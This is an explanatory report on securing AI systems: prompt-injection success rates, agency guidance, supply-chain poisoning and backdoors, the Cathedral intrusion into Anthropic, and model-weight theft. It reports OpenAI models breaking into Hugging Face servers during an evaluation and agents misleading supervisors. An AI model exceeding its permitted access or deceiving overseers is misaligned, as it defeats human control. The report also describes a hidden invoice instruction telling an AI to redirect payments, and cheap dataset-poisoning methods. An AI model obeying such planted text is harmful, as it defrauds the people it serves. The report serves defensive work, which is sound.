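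Even a success rate of half a percent leaves a system exposed if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.005 and n = 200, that is 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, since some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios. The competition also favoured attackers, who could see the conversation the agent was working on and knew exactly which action to aim for. However, 44 of the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models, so an attacker could develop attacks on a strong model and use them on weaker ones.

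Gray Swan also tested Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Reflection AI reports that single injection attempts rarely worked, but that the attacker could still find one that did in most scenarios. Gray Swan used different software around the model, so this was not a test of the policy in the table. It still shows that a system can have a high chance of eventually being broken into even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed.

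Newer models are still vulnerable. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests published in October, found that attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average across the models it covered. The rate was 26.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano, so neither size nor ability is a reliable guide to how well a model resists attack. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested models against AI attackers that revised their attempts. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon from Google's current generation, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% when the attacker had the full query budget.

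### Defences outside the model

Defences that rely on the model's own judgement have a poor record against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke 12 well-known defences, fully or substantially, and criticised the habit of testing new defences on old lists of attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to test nine arrangements meant to stop a model from revealing secrets in its instructions. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that did not fail used ordinary code to check each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

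That result is striking, but a secret is unusually easy to check for, because a program can search for a pattern specified in advance. That kind of check can't easily identify a purchase order that the utility's engineer didn't want.

David C recommends limiting what agents can do through fixed rules enforced by ordinary software. One version gives a model the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so an assistant that opens an outsider's email temporarily loses the tools that outsiders should not have. Vassilev and colleagues describe another version that divides the work between models with different permissions, so that the model reading the email has no tools and a separate model uses the tools without reading the email directly.

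How well the more elaborate versions work is less certain. Some of them label each piece of information with its source and use the labels to approve or block an agent's actions. In June, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treated it as an open question whether these systems would survive a strong attacker who knows their rules. Such an attacker might forge the labels or persuade a user to approve a harmful action. Removing a tool is safer, because an email can't make the assistant use a purchasing tool it doesn't have. But the utility's engineers would then have to order the parts themselves, which is one of the jobs they bought the assistant to do.

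## What cyber agencies advise organisations that build or use AI

Nobody can yet make a language model reliably ignore a malicious email, so most official advice concerns the system around the model: what it can reach, who is responsible for it and how quickly someone can stop it. The agencies start from "secure by design", a principle they already applied to ordinary software. Under this principle, a product's makers should build in security from the start and take responsibility for it, instead of leaving customers to find the right settings.

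### Four stages in the life of a system

Britain's NCSC and America's CISA applied this principle to AI in *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which they published in November 2023 with agencies from 16 other countries. The Australian Signals Directorate (2023), one of the partners, lists France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI among the others. The guidelines follow a system through four stages:

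1. **Design.** Developers check that the task needs AI at all, then work out what would happen if the AI part misbehaved or an attacker took it over. If it can change files or send output to other systems, they restrict which actions it can take, with fail-safes outside the model if necessary.
2. **Development.** They record where their models, data and prompts came from, and keep earlier versions they can return to. They treat a model from someone else as untrusted code, because a model file can contain a program that runs when the file is opened.
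3. **Deployment.** They protect the model from theft and tampering, attack it themselves before release, and write a plan for incidents.
4. **Operation and maintenance.** They monitor what goes into the system and what comes out. They also treat a major change to the model, data or prompts as a new version that needs testing again, since rewording a prompt can change how an AI product behaves.

The agencies place most of the responsibility on the provider, because customers usually can't see enough of a system to judge its risks. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell its customers about it and how to use the product safely. Prompt injection is such a risk, so the company that sold the water utility its maintenance assistant should have explained it before anyone connected the assistant to purchasing. The guidelines also call for secure default settings and for audit logs at no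 extra charge.

The utility bought its AI products, so it is closer to the intended audience of *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA published with its Five Eyes partners in April 2024. According to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the advice is for organisations that run AI systems that others developed. It covers fixing known vulnerabilities in those systems, and detecting and responding to attacks on them. Companion documents cover the data used to train and run AI, and the use of AI in operational technology.

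ANSSI and BSI co-published the 2023 advice on restricting an AI system's actions, but neither co-wrote the stricter 2026 guidance on agents. BSI also has a catalogue of criteria for evaluating the security of AI cloud services throughout their life cycle. A buyer can check a service against criteria more easily than against a general principle.

### Stricter advice for agents

The May 2026 guidance on agents, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with its Five Eyes partners, was the alliance's first specifically on that subject, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). It groups the risks into five classes:

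- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals its credentials.
- Design and configuration risks come from a poor set-up. In one of the agencies' examples, a customer-support agent checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker who later takes over its scheduling add-on can use the old approval to reach customer accounts, and then moves on to billing and refunds.
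- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or misleads the people supervising it.
- Structural risks come from connecting agents to each other. One agent may invent an answer that the next accepts as fact.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents each make part of a decision, such as approving a payment, and nobody can work out which one caused a mistake.

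The agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and expand an AI agent's freedom in stages. Until standards mature, organisations should plan for agents to behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The agencies also suggest asking whether a tedious process could be dropped, which is cheaper and safer than automating it.

The agencies don't rank their recommendations, though some offer stronger protection than others. They list filters for malicious instructions and a second agent that checks the first alongside hard limits on what an agent can do. As the tests of prompt injection showed, defences that depend on a model's judgement tend to fail against an attacker who adapts, and a message that fools one agent may also fool its checker. An organisation with little time should start with the limits that ordinary software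 enforces.

### NIST's profile and overlays

NIST's draft profile for AI builds on the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide that sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each desired outcome, Megas and colleagues propose a priority from 1 to 3 in each of three areas (Secure, Defend and Thwart) and note what AI changes. For example, giving AI systems their own traceable identities is priority 1 for securing AI and priority 2 for AI-enabled defence.

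The draft gives incident planning only priority 3 for securing AI, although its advice on this is some of the most practical it contains. It tells staff to cut the model's access to data, tools or networks, find the cause in the logs, and restore a stable earlier model, perhaps with an earlier dataset. In many other entries, it states only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. This is useful to know, but readers have to search about 70 pages of tables to find where AI makes a difference.

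The draft is still under review, and NIST held three more working sessions on it in April and May 2026.

The overlays are meant to be more specific. NIST maintains a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and an overlay adapts the relevant ones to a particular kind of system. NIST plans overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. It had intended to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. But the latest text listed on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, is an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. NIST's October update to the page announced the project's new name. The page has no finished overlay for agents.

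That month, NIST, NSA and CISA also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that exceed their instructions. The practices range from monitoring an agent to shutting it down and notifying the government. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. An agent that obeys a fraudster's email would not count, because an attacker instructed it, but many of the same steps would help.

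### An agent that reads email and pays invoices

Suppose the water utility's accounts office receives 600 invoices a month in a shared mailbox. It wants an agent to read each email, match the invoice to a purchase order, answer the supplier's questions and pay the bill. To save time, the office lets the agent use a clerk's login, which gives it access to the whole mail system and the finance software.

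A fraudster then sends an invoice in the name of the utility's pipe supplier. It contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading it to replace the supplier's bank details with new ones and pay the outstanding balance today. If the agent obeys, the utility loses the money.

The office should first apply least privilege. The agent needs to read the invoice mailbox, look up purchase orders and prepare payments. It doesn't need to open other mailboxes, change bank details or send email outside the utility. The finance software should enforce these limits at every request, rather than relying on the agent's instructions. The fraudster's message now fails, because the agent has no tool for changing bank details. But the agent must still read emails from strangers, so a stranger could trick it into preparing a payment for goods that never arrived. The office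 also has to answer its suppliers itself, because the agent can't email them.

Next, the agent gets its own account and key instead of using the clerk's login. Anyone who steals the key gets only the agent's limited access, and the utility can cancel the key without locking out the clerk. Investigators can also tell the agent's actions from the clerk's. A separate identity doesn't help if someone tricks the agent, because the agent then acts under its own valid credentials.

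A payment is hard to reverse, so a person should approve each one before the money leaves. In this case, a clerk reviewing the payment might notice that nobody ordered the goods. The Australian centre and its partners want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could manipulate it into skipping approval.

A clerk who approves 600 payments a month, nearly all of them correct, will get used to clicking "yes". The fraudster may also have influenced the agent's summary, so the clerk should see the original invoice next to the order. If the office lets payments under £500 through automatically, it would also need a daily limit, because twenty false invoices for £450 each would cost it £9,000.

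A good log helps the utility discover a fraud and find every payment the agent prepared after reading the false invoice. It should record which emails the agent read, which tools it used, which payments it prepared and who approved them. The agencies advise preventing agents from writing to logs, and having a person review any request to delete one before it is carried out. A log would not stop the first payment, and somebody has to read it. The agencies acknowledge that agents produce huge, repetitive logs, so a small office might set alerts for a few events, such as the first payment to a new account.

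Finally, the utility needs a way to switch the agent off without relying on the agent itself. An administrator should be able to disable its account and revoke its keys. This limits how long an incident lasts, but payments already queued at the bank will go out unless someone cancels them. If the agent has a memory, the fraudster's text may still be in it when the agent restarts. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore advise verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. In the meantime, staff must be able to process invoices by hand.

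The resulting agent sorts invoices, matches them to orders and prepares payments, which is probably most of the tedious work. The main remaining danger is that a tired clerk will approve a plausible false payment, a risk that accounts offices also faced before AI.

Even this limited agent may break the agencies' rule that agents should do only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, because invoices contain bank details and prices. Taken literally, the rule would make much of the same guidance unnecessary, including its advice on human approval for high-impact actions. The rule makes more sense as a starting point that an organisation should depart from only once it has controls like these.

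### Is the advice used, and does it work?

There is little public evidence on how many organisations follow this advice, or whether those that do suffer less harm. The closest evidence comes from participants in NIST's workshops. More than 400 people attended one on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports findings on gaps in preparedness and response. NIST now plans to update its general incident response guidelines. Organisations in general may be less prepared than those at the workshop, since people who attend are probably more interested in the subject than most.

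The evidence for some individual controls is better. The tests of prompt injection defences described earlier partly support the agencies' preference for limits outside the model, but they don't show whether governance policies or staff training reduce attacks on AI systems.

Organisations have also complained that too much guidance overlaps. NIST's *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop* records that participants in April 2025 wanted less redundancy between frameworks and a profile that would suit organisations of different sizes. At the second workshop, in January 2026, participants told NIST that smaller or overwhelmed organisations needed help with implementation and with managing risk in general. They also asked for more examples involving agents.

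Their complaint is easy to understand. The May 2026 guidance on agents is 30 pages long, refers readers to 31 further resources and ends with a list of security prerequisites. NIST's profile assumes that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme. A company with a single IT technician may not have such a programme, and the technician is unlikely to have time to compare the documents.

NIST responds that nobody has to use everything. It presents the profile as a supplement to existing frameworks and tells organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions from the overlays as apply to them. But working out which suggestions apply takes expertise that a small organisation lacks. Participants requested a version of the profile that users can filter, which would help somewhat.

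In January, some participants asked NIST not to be too specific, because technology changes quickly and detailed advice would soon be out of date. Dividing the work between a general profile and detailed overlays is a reasonable way to satisfy both them and those who want more detail, but until the overlays are finished, small organisations have only the general profile.

They would probably benefit more from better products than from better guidance. If the invoice agent came with free logs, a working off switch and no permission to change bank details, the accounts office would have much of the protection described above without reading any guidance. The 2023 guidelines already recommend that providers include secure defaults and free logs, but they are not binding.

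## Supply-chain risk in AI

A company that sells an invoice agent or a maintenance assistant has usually built only a small part of it. It rents or downloads a language model that another firm trained, and adds software from dozens of other suppliers. A water utility that buys the product depends on all of these companies, though its contract probably names only one.

The supply chain behind the utility's assistant has six layers:

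- Training data includes text from the public web, licensed documents and, in this case, repair records from other utilities.
- Pretrained models come from the few firms that can afford to train a large model from nothing. Other developers adapt these models, and may inherit their flaws.
- Software libraries load the model, pass it text and return its answers. Most are free, and each depends on further libraries.
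- Agent tools connect the model to email, manuals and the parts-ordering system.
- Cloud computing supplies the machines, which often belong to Amazon, Microsoft or Google.
- Chips do the calculations. Nvidia designs most of the specialised ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

People use "supply-chain risk" for three dangers. An attacker may tamper with a component before the utility installs it. An attacker may break into a supplier and use the data or access the supplier holds. Or a supplier with a sound product may stop providing it, by its own choice or because a government forbids it.

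The remedies differ and sometimes conflict. Checking a model file for tampering does not protect an organisation whose payroll provider loses its passwords. A second supplier helps if the first withdraws its service, but it also gives attackers another company to break into.

### Tampered models and data

A downloaded model can run malicious code as soon as someone loads it. Developers have long saved models with pickle, a standard feature of the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, some of which make Python call a named function. A legitimate file uses this feature to create the arrays that hold the model's weights. An attacker can instead use it to call the function that runs operating-system commands, with a command that fetches malware. The command runs while the file loads, with the permissions of the engineer who opened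 it. The attacker can leave the weights unchanged, so the model works normally afterwards and gives users no reason to investigate.

Safer file formats leave out the executable instructions. A file in the safetensors format contains a header giving the name, number type and shape of each array, followed by the numbers themselves. The program that loads it only has to copy numbers into memory. This prevents the pickle attack and has few drawbacks, so there is rarely a good reason to accept a pickle file from a stranger. But some models come with their own Python code, which can also be malicious, and a safetensors file can hold the weights of a model with a backdoor as easily as a pickle file can.

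The utility also needs to know that it has the file the maker published. The maker can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, and the utility can recompute it after downloading and check that the two match. Changing even one weight changes the hash. An attacker who controls the download site could replace both the file and the hash, so the maker should also sign the file with a private key stored elsewhere. A provenance record adds the file's history, such as the base model, the data and the people who made changes. If researchers later find a backdoor in the base model, the record shows which products may have inherited it. None of these measures guarantees that a file is harmless, because a maker may unknowingly train a model on poisoned data and then sign it.

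NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, applies similar methods to data. It lists ten practices, including tracking where data came from, checking hashes, and requiring anyone who revises a dataset to sign the revision. It also describes two cheap ways to poison public datasets.

In split-view poisoning, an attacker exploits datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. When the owner of a listed site lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put up different content, which later users of the dataset will download. According to the guidance, about $1,000 often buys enough control to poison a dataset effectively, and $60 may be enough for COYO-700M. Curators can publish a hash of each item so that users can discard anything that has changed. Users will also lose some harmless items this way, because site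 owners edit and compress their pictures for ordinary reasons.

Frontrunning exploits the timing of data snapshots. Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month, so an attacker can edit pages just before one is taken and have the edits copied before volunteers undo them. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. That would be roughly 450,000 of the English edition's approximately seven million articles. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor. Wikipedia could randomise the order of its snapshots or hold back new edits for review, though reviewers may miss subtle changes.

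Text crawled from the open web is harder to protect because it has no curator and no original version to hash. The agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites, and they advise organisations that cannot check crawled data not to use it. Few companies can check it, so most have to rely on the developer of their model. The agencies therefore want developers to certify that their training data contains no known compromised material. This gives buyers someone to hold responsible, but it does not cover poisoned data that nobody has found.

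The guidance recommends adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but experiments by Souly and colleagues later that year suggest that this helps little. The guidance also treats gradual changes in a model's performance as a probable sign of natural drift, and abrupt changes as a probable sign of attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but a patient attacker could make the change gradual.

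In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face during an evaluation (Fortune, 2026). This is not a confirmed case of tampering, but it shows a weak point in the AI supply chain. Hugging Face runs the best-known site for sharing AI models, and an intruder who could alter files there might reach everyone who downloads them. That risk is a good argument for keeping signing keys away from the download site.

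The other case concerns agent tools, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI assistants to other systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built on MCP. In controlled experiments, they bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services, and they found ways in which flawed tools could expose private networks. By late November, five flaws that the researchers had made public had fixes, but many that they had reported privately did not. The count of vulnerabilities comes from the firm and gives little indication of how serious they are. Still, these tools often have access to email and finance systems, so the utility should check them at least as carefully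 as the model.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral said that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that allows outsiders to test the company's systems and report what they find. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes the route as ordinary third-party software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

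Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as limited. Customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code and its model weights remained safe, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026). The researchers did reach some business contact details and basic account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's story. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before the start-up reported it, which suggests that the monitoring missed the rest. Anthropic also said that it cut off access the same day.

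The two companies also disagree about how hard the break-in was. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to get into Anthropic's own software and gave up before turning to the business tools. If so, the 12-hour figure excludes the failed attempts, and Anthropic's own software held up better than its suppliers'. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it followed good research practice and kept its data access to a minimum.

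Cathedral and Anthropic both had commercial reasons to shape the story. Cathedral sells AI security tools and has contracts with three federal agencies, while Anthropic was less than a month from its stock market debut. But they agree on the main point, that Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's internal data through other companies' software. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post. He called third-party connections a problem for everyone and said Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

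Such connections often depend on a stored key. A sales tool linked to a company's email or Slack may keep a key that lets it read messages at any time, so a flaw in the tool can expose everything the key gives access to. Cathedral has not published the vulnerabilities, so it is unclear whether this happened at Anthropic. Cathedral notified the software vendors but withheld their names for security reasons. Withholding the names gives the vendors time to repair the flaws, but their other customers cannot tell whether they were exposed too.

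A customer can't fix its suppliers' software, but it can limit what their tools can access and keep a way to switch them off, as with the invoice agent, and it can set their keys to expire. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic switched off the affected products until the vendors confirmed a repair. A waterworks would find it harder to switch off a supplier's remote maintenance service if its pumps depended on it, so it should work out in advance how to operate without one.

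### Depending on a supplier that may go away

A supplier can be a risk even if nobody attacks it. A company that rents out a model can retire it, change its terms or raise the price, and a government can intervene, so customers can lose access. The suspension of Anthropic models in June 2026 is an example. Switching to another model takes work because developers write and test their prompts for a particular model, and the replacement may be less resistant to prompt injection.

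American companies make most leading AI models and run the largest cloud services outside China, so a US government decision could affect a hospital in Europe. Using two model providers reduces this risk only partly, because both may be American and may rent machines from the same cloud company.

Open-weight models offer more protection because their makers can't take back a copy that the utility has already downloaded. But many of the strongest are Chinese, which raises other worries.

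CAISSI (then called CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. It found that agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When the testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

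Differences that large gave a company good reason to hesitate before building an agent on that model. But the evaluation found weak safeguards, not deliberate sabotage, and the department that published it also promotes American AI abroad. The results also don't apply to all Chinese models. In Reflection AI's prompt injection tests, China's Kimi K3 resisted almost every attack, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B did much worse. A buyer would learn more from testing a model than from knowing where it was made, though tests may miss a backdoor in any model.

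Several governments have restricted DeepSeek. In early 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked its chatbot, Texas banned it from state government devices, and Australia ordered federal agencies to remove its products and web services. The case for these bans is strongest for the app, which sends users' prompts to a company subject to Chinese law. A copy of the model running on a utility's own servers sends nothing to China unless the software around it does. A broad ban may cover both, so if a utility keeps a Chinese model as a backup for an American one, its own government might prohibit its use.

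### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, declared Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's contracts barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contracts to permit any lawful use and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, but the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this chronology, drawing on the later court opinion.

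The department argued that Anthropic could alter Claude's weights and safeguards, and might therefore stop it from working during an operation. It cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch.'"

The department had made two designations under different laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the one made under the narrower law. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found that it was unlawful retaliation and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to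 uphold the other designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law defines supply-chain risk more broadly.

The majority's argument depended on that definition, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The judges held that the definition doesn't require a bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but pointed out that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions for ever. They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public views on AI policy. Judge Henderson, dissenting, replied that the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", which imply deceit. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the government's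 terms or risk the same label.

The department's worry about dependence was reasonable, since no army wants a supplier to decide which missions its software will support. But every developer of a leading model shapes the model's behaviour through training, so the majority's test could apply to any of them that refuses the department's terms. When a supplier openly disagrees over terms, a buyer can usually choose another. This designation goes further by also barring Claude from work that contractors do for the department. Congress may have meant the law to cover such cases, as the majority held, but a supplier that openly states its limits then receives the same designation as one that commits sabotage.

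The exclusion remains in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

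### The AI bill of materials

One reason the majority gave for allowing a complete exclusion was that examining every way each main contractor might use Claude would have taken too much time and money. Organisations have the same difficulty when they search their systems for a tampered library or a breached supplier's product. An AI bill of materials, a structured list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system, should make the search much quicker.

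The idea comes from the software bill of materials, or SBOM, which lists the parts of an ordinary program. BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out a version for AI. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed it with a list of minimum contents, which the cyber agencies of all seven countries published with the European Commission. The German and Italian agencies led the work. The list has 50 fields in seven groups:

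- The metadata describe the list itself, including who wrote it and when.
- The system fields cover the product as a whole, including its components and the flow of data between them.
- The model fields identify each model and describe its origin, training and licence.
- The dataset fields cover content, provenance and sensitivity.
- The infrastructure fields list supporting software and link to a separate list of hardware.
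- The security fields describe protections and link to known vulnerabilities.
- The performance fields cover measures such as resistance to manipulation and uptime.

An invented company, Pumpworks, might supply the following entries for the utility's maintenance assistant.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| SBOM author and timestamp | Pumpworks Software, 2 November 2026 |
| System name and version | Pumpworks Assistant 3.2 |
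| System data flow | Reads manuals, sensor histories and supplier emails; writes work orders and parts orders |
| Model name and producer | PW-Maintain 8B, Pumpworks Software |
| Model description | Fine-tuned from another company's open-weight model, version 2.0 |
| Model hash value and algorithm | 7c1e…b904, SHA-256 |
| Dataset provenance | 40,000 repair reports from six utilities; base model trained on a web crawl, details unknown |
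| Infrastructure software | Model-serving library 0.9.3; email connector 1.4 |
| Vulnerability referencing | Link to Pumpworks' security notices |

If someone discloses a flaw in version 1.4 of the email connector, the utility can search its lists and find out within minutes that it is affected. Even an entry of "unknown" is useful, because the buyer can see what to ask before signing the contract.

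The G7 list supplements the general requirements for software, which CISA and agencies from several other countries updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* explains that the update replaces an American list from 2021 and covers AI software too. It tells organisations both to produce these lists and to request them when they buy software. The G7 list is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that parallel obligations in the EU's AI Act will be binding once they take effect.

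The main objection is that a list of parts can't reveal a hidden behaviour in a model. Suppose an attacker had placed 250 poisoned documents in the web crawl used to train Pumpworks' base model. Every entry in the table could still be accurate. The hash would match, because the utility would have received exactly the model that Pumpworks shipped, backdoor included. A scanner that compares the list with databases of known vulnerabilities would miss the backdoor until somebody discovered and reported it.

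The objection is correct, but the list is still useful. Once someone finds the backdoor, the utility can see that the affected model underlies its assistant and switch the assistant off. Without the list, the utility might have to wait for Pumpworks to tell it. The G7 group itself says that a bill of materials is not sufficient, and that organisations must connect it to tools for finding and managing vulnerabilities. Detecting unknown backdoors requires testing and research on the models themselves.

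A customer who rents a hosted model over the internet never receives the weights, so they cannot compute the hash. The G7 group tells anyone compiling a bill of materials to mark a hash as unknown if they do not have the file. The provider could supply the information, but it may regard its training data as a trade secret. It may also update the model without notice, which would leave the customer's list out of date. A bill of materials therefore works best for open-weight models and ordinary software libraries, and less well for the rented models that many agents depend on.

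The group also considered a field for how much an AI system can decide on its own, which would help a buyer judge how much damage a compromised system could do. It left the field out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) expects the list to change as the technology develops. Autonomy would be a good addition, because two assistants with the same model and libraries can have very similar lists even if only one of them needs an engineer's approval to buy parts with the utility's money.

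## Protecting AI developers and their models from theft

A company that sells access to a model can refuse a request or close a customer's account, but it has no such control over a stolen copy of the weights.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why protecting model weights is an unusual problem. Weights combine the results of everything that went into training, including computing that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both announced in 2023. A thief can use the model without paying for that training again, but needs machines to run it, at a cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. By 2024, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models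 of its time had leaked irreversibly.

A model's weights are large, which makes them harder to steal. Reflection AI's Beam has 501 billion parameters, so at two bytes each its weights take up about a terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in under 15 minutes. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, the same copy takes more than 11 days, and the model can still send users over 100,000 words a second. A patient thief could still take the weights in pieces, so outgoing traffic also needs monitoring.

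### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SLs), each based on the kind of attacker it would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual criminals, skilled groups with other priorities |
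| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading cyber powers on routine operations | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | A dedicated team that tailors its research to one target |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. It does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, fewer people have access to the weights, and they work through software that lets them use the model without copying it. SL4 adds isolated storage and a hardware-enforced limit on outgoing data.

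These levels are useful for comparing developers, but RAND says its lists of measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A developer could carry out every SL3 measure and still lose its weights to a criminal gang.

### What developers claim, and who has checked

Many AI developers promise to protect their models' weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found such promises in 11 developers' policies. Google DeepMind's policy has used RAND's scale, recommending protection that rises from about SL2 to about SL4 as a model becomes more capable.

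It is harder to find out what level a developer has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that this information is not public and offers a personal estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3 but doesn't give the basis for that estimate. If that estimate is right, their models are fairly safe from criminals but not from a determined foreign state.

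The essay's examples are mixed. Anthropic has adopted one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and part of another, a limit on outgoing traffic, which it enforces through the network instead of the hardware. But in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached its Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, and a month earlier the company had accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code. Nobody is known to have taken weights in either case, or in the October intrusion through third-party software. Still, a company at SL2 should have supplier access and configuration errors under control.

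Preventing the theft of its models is among the aims of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Anthropic's scaling policy describes the roadmap's aims as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and states that the company can't commit to following alone the recommendations it makes for the whole industry. A reasonable argument for this position is that a thief needs only one leading developer with weak security, so a company that tightens its own may fall behind without making the world much safer. Anthropic also has a financial interest in this argument, because it would have to pay for the security work.

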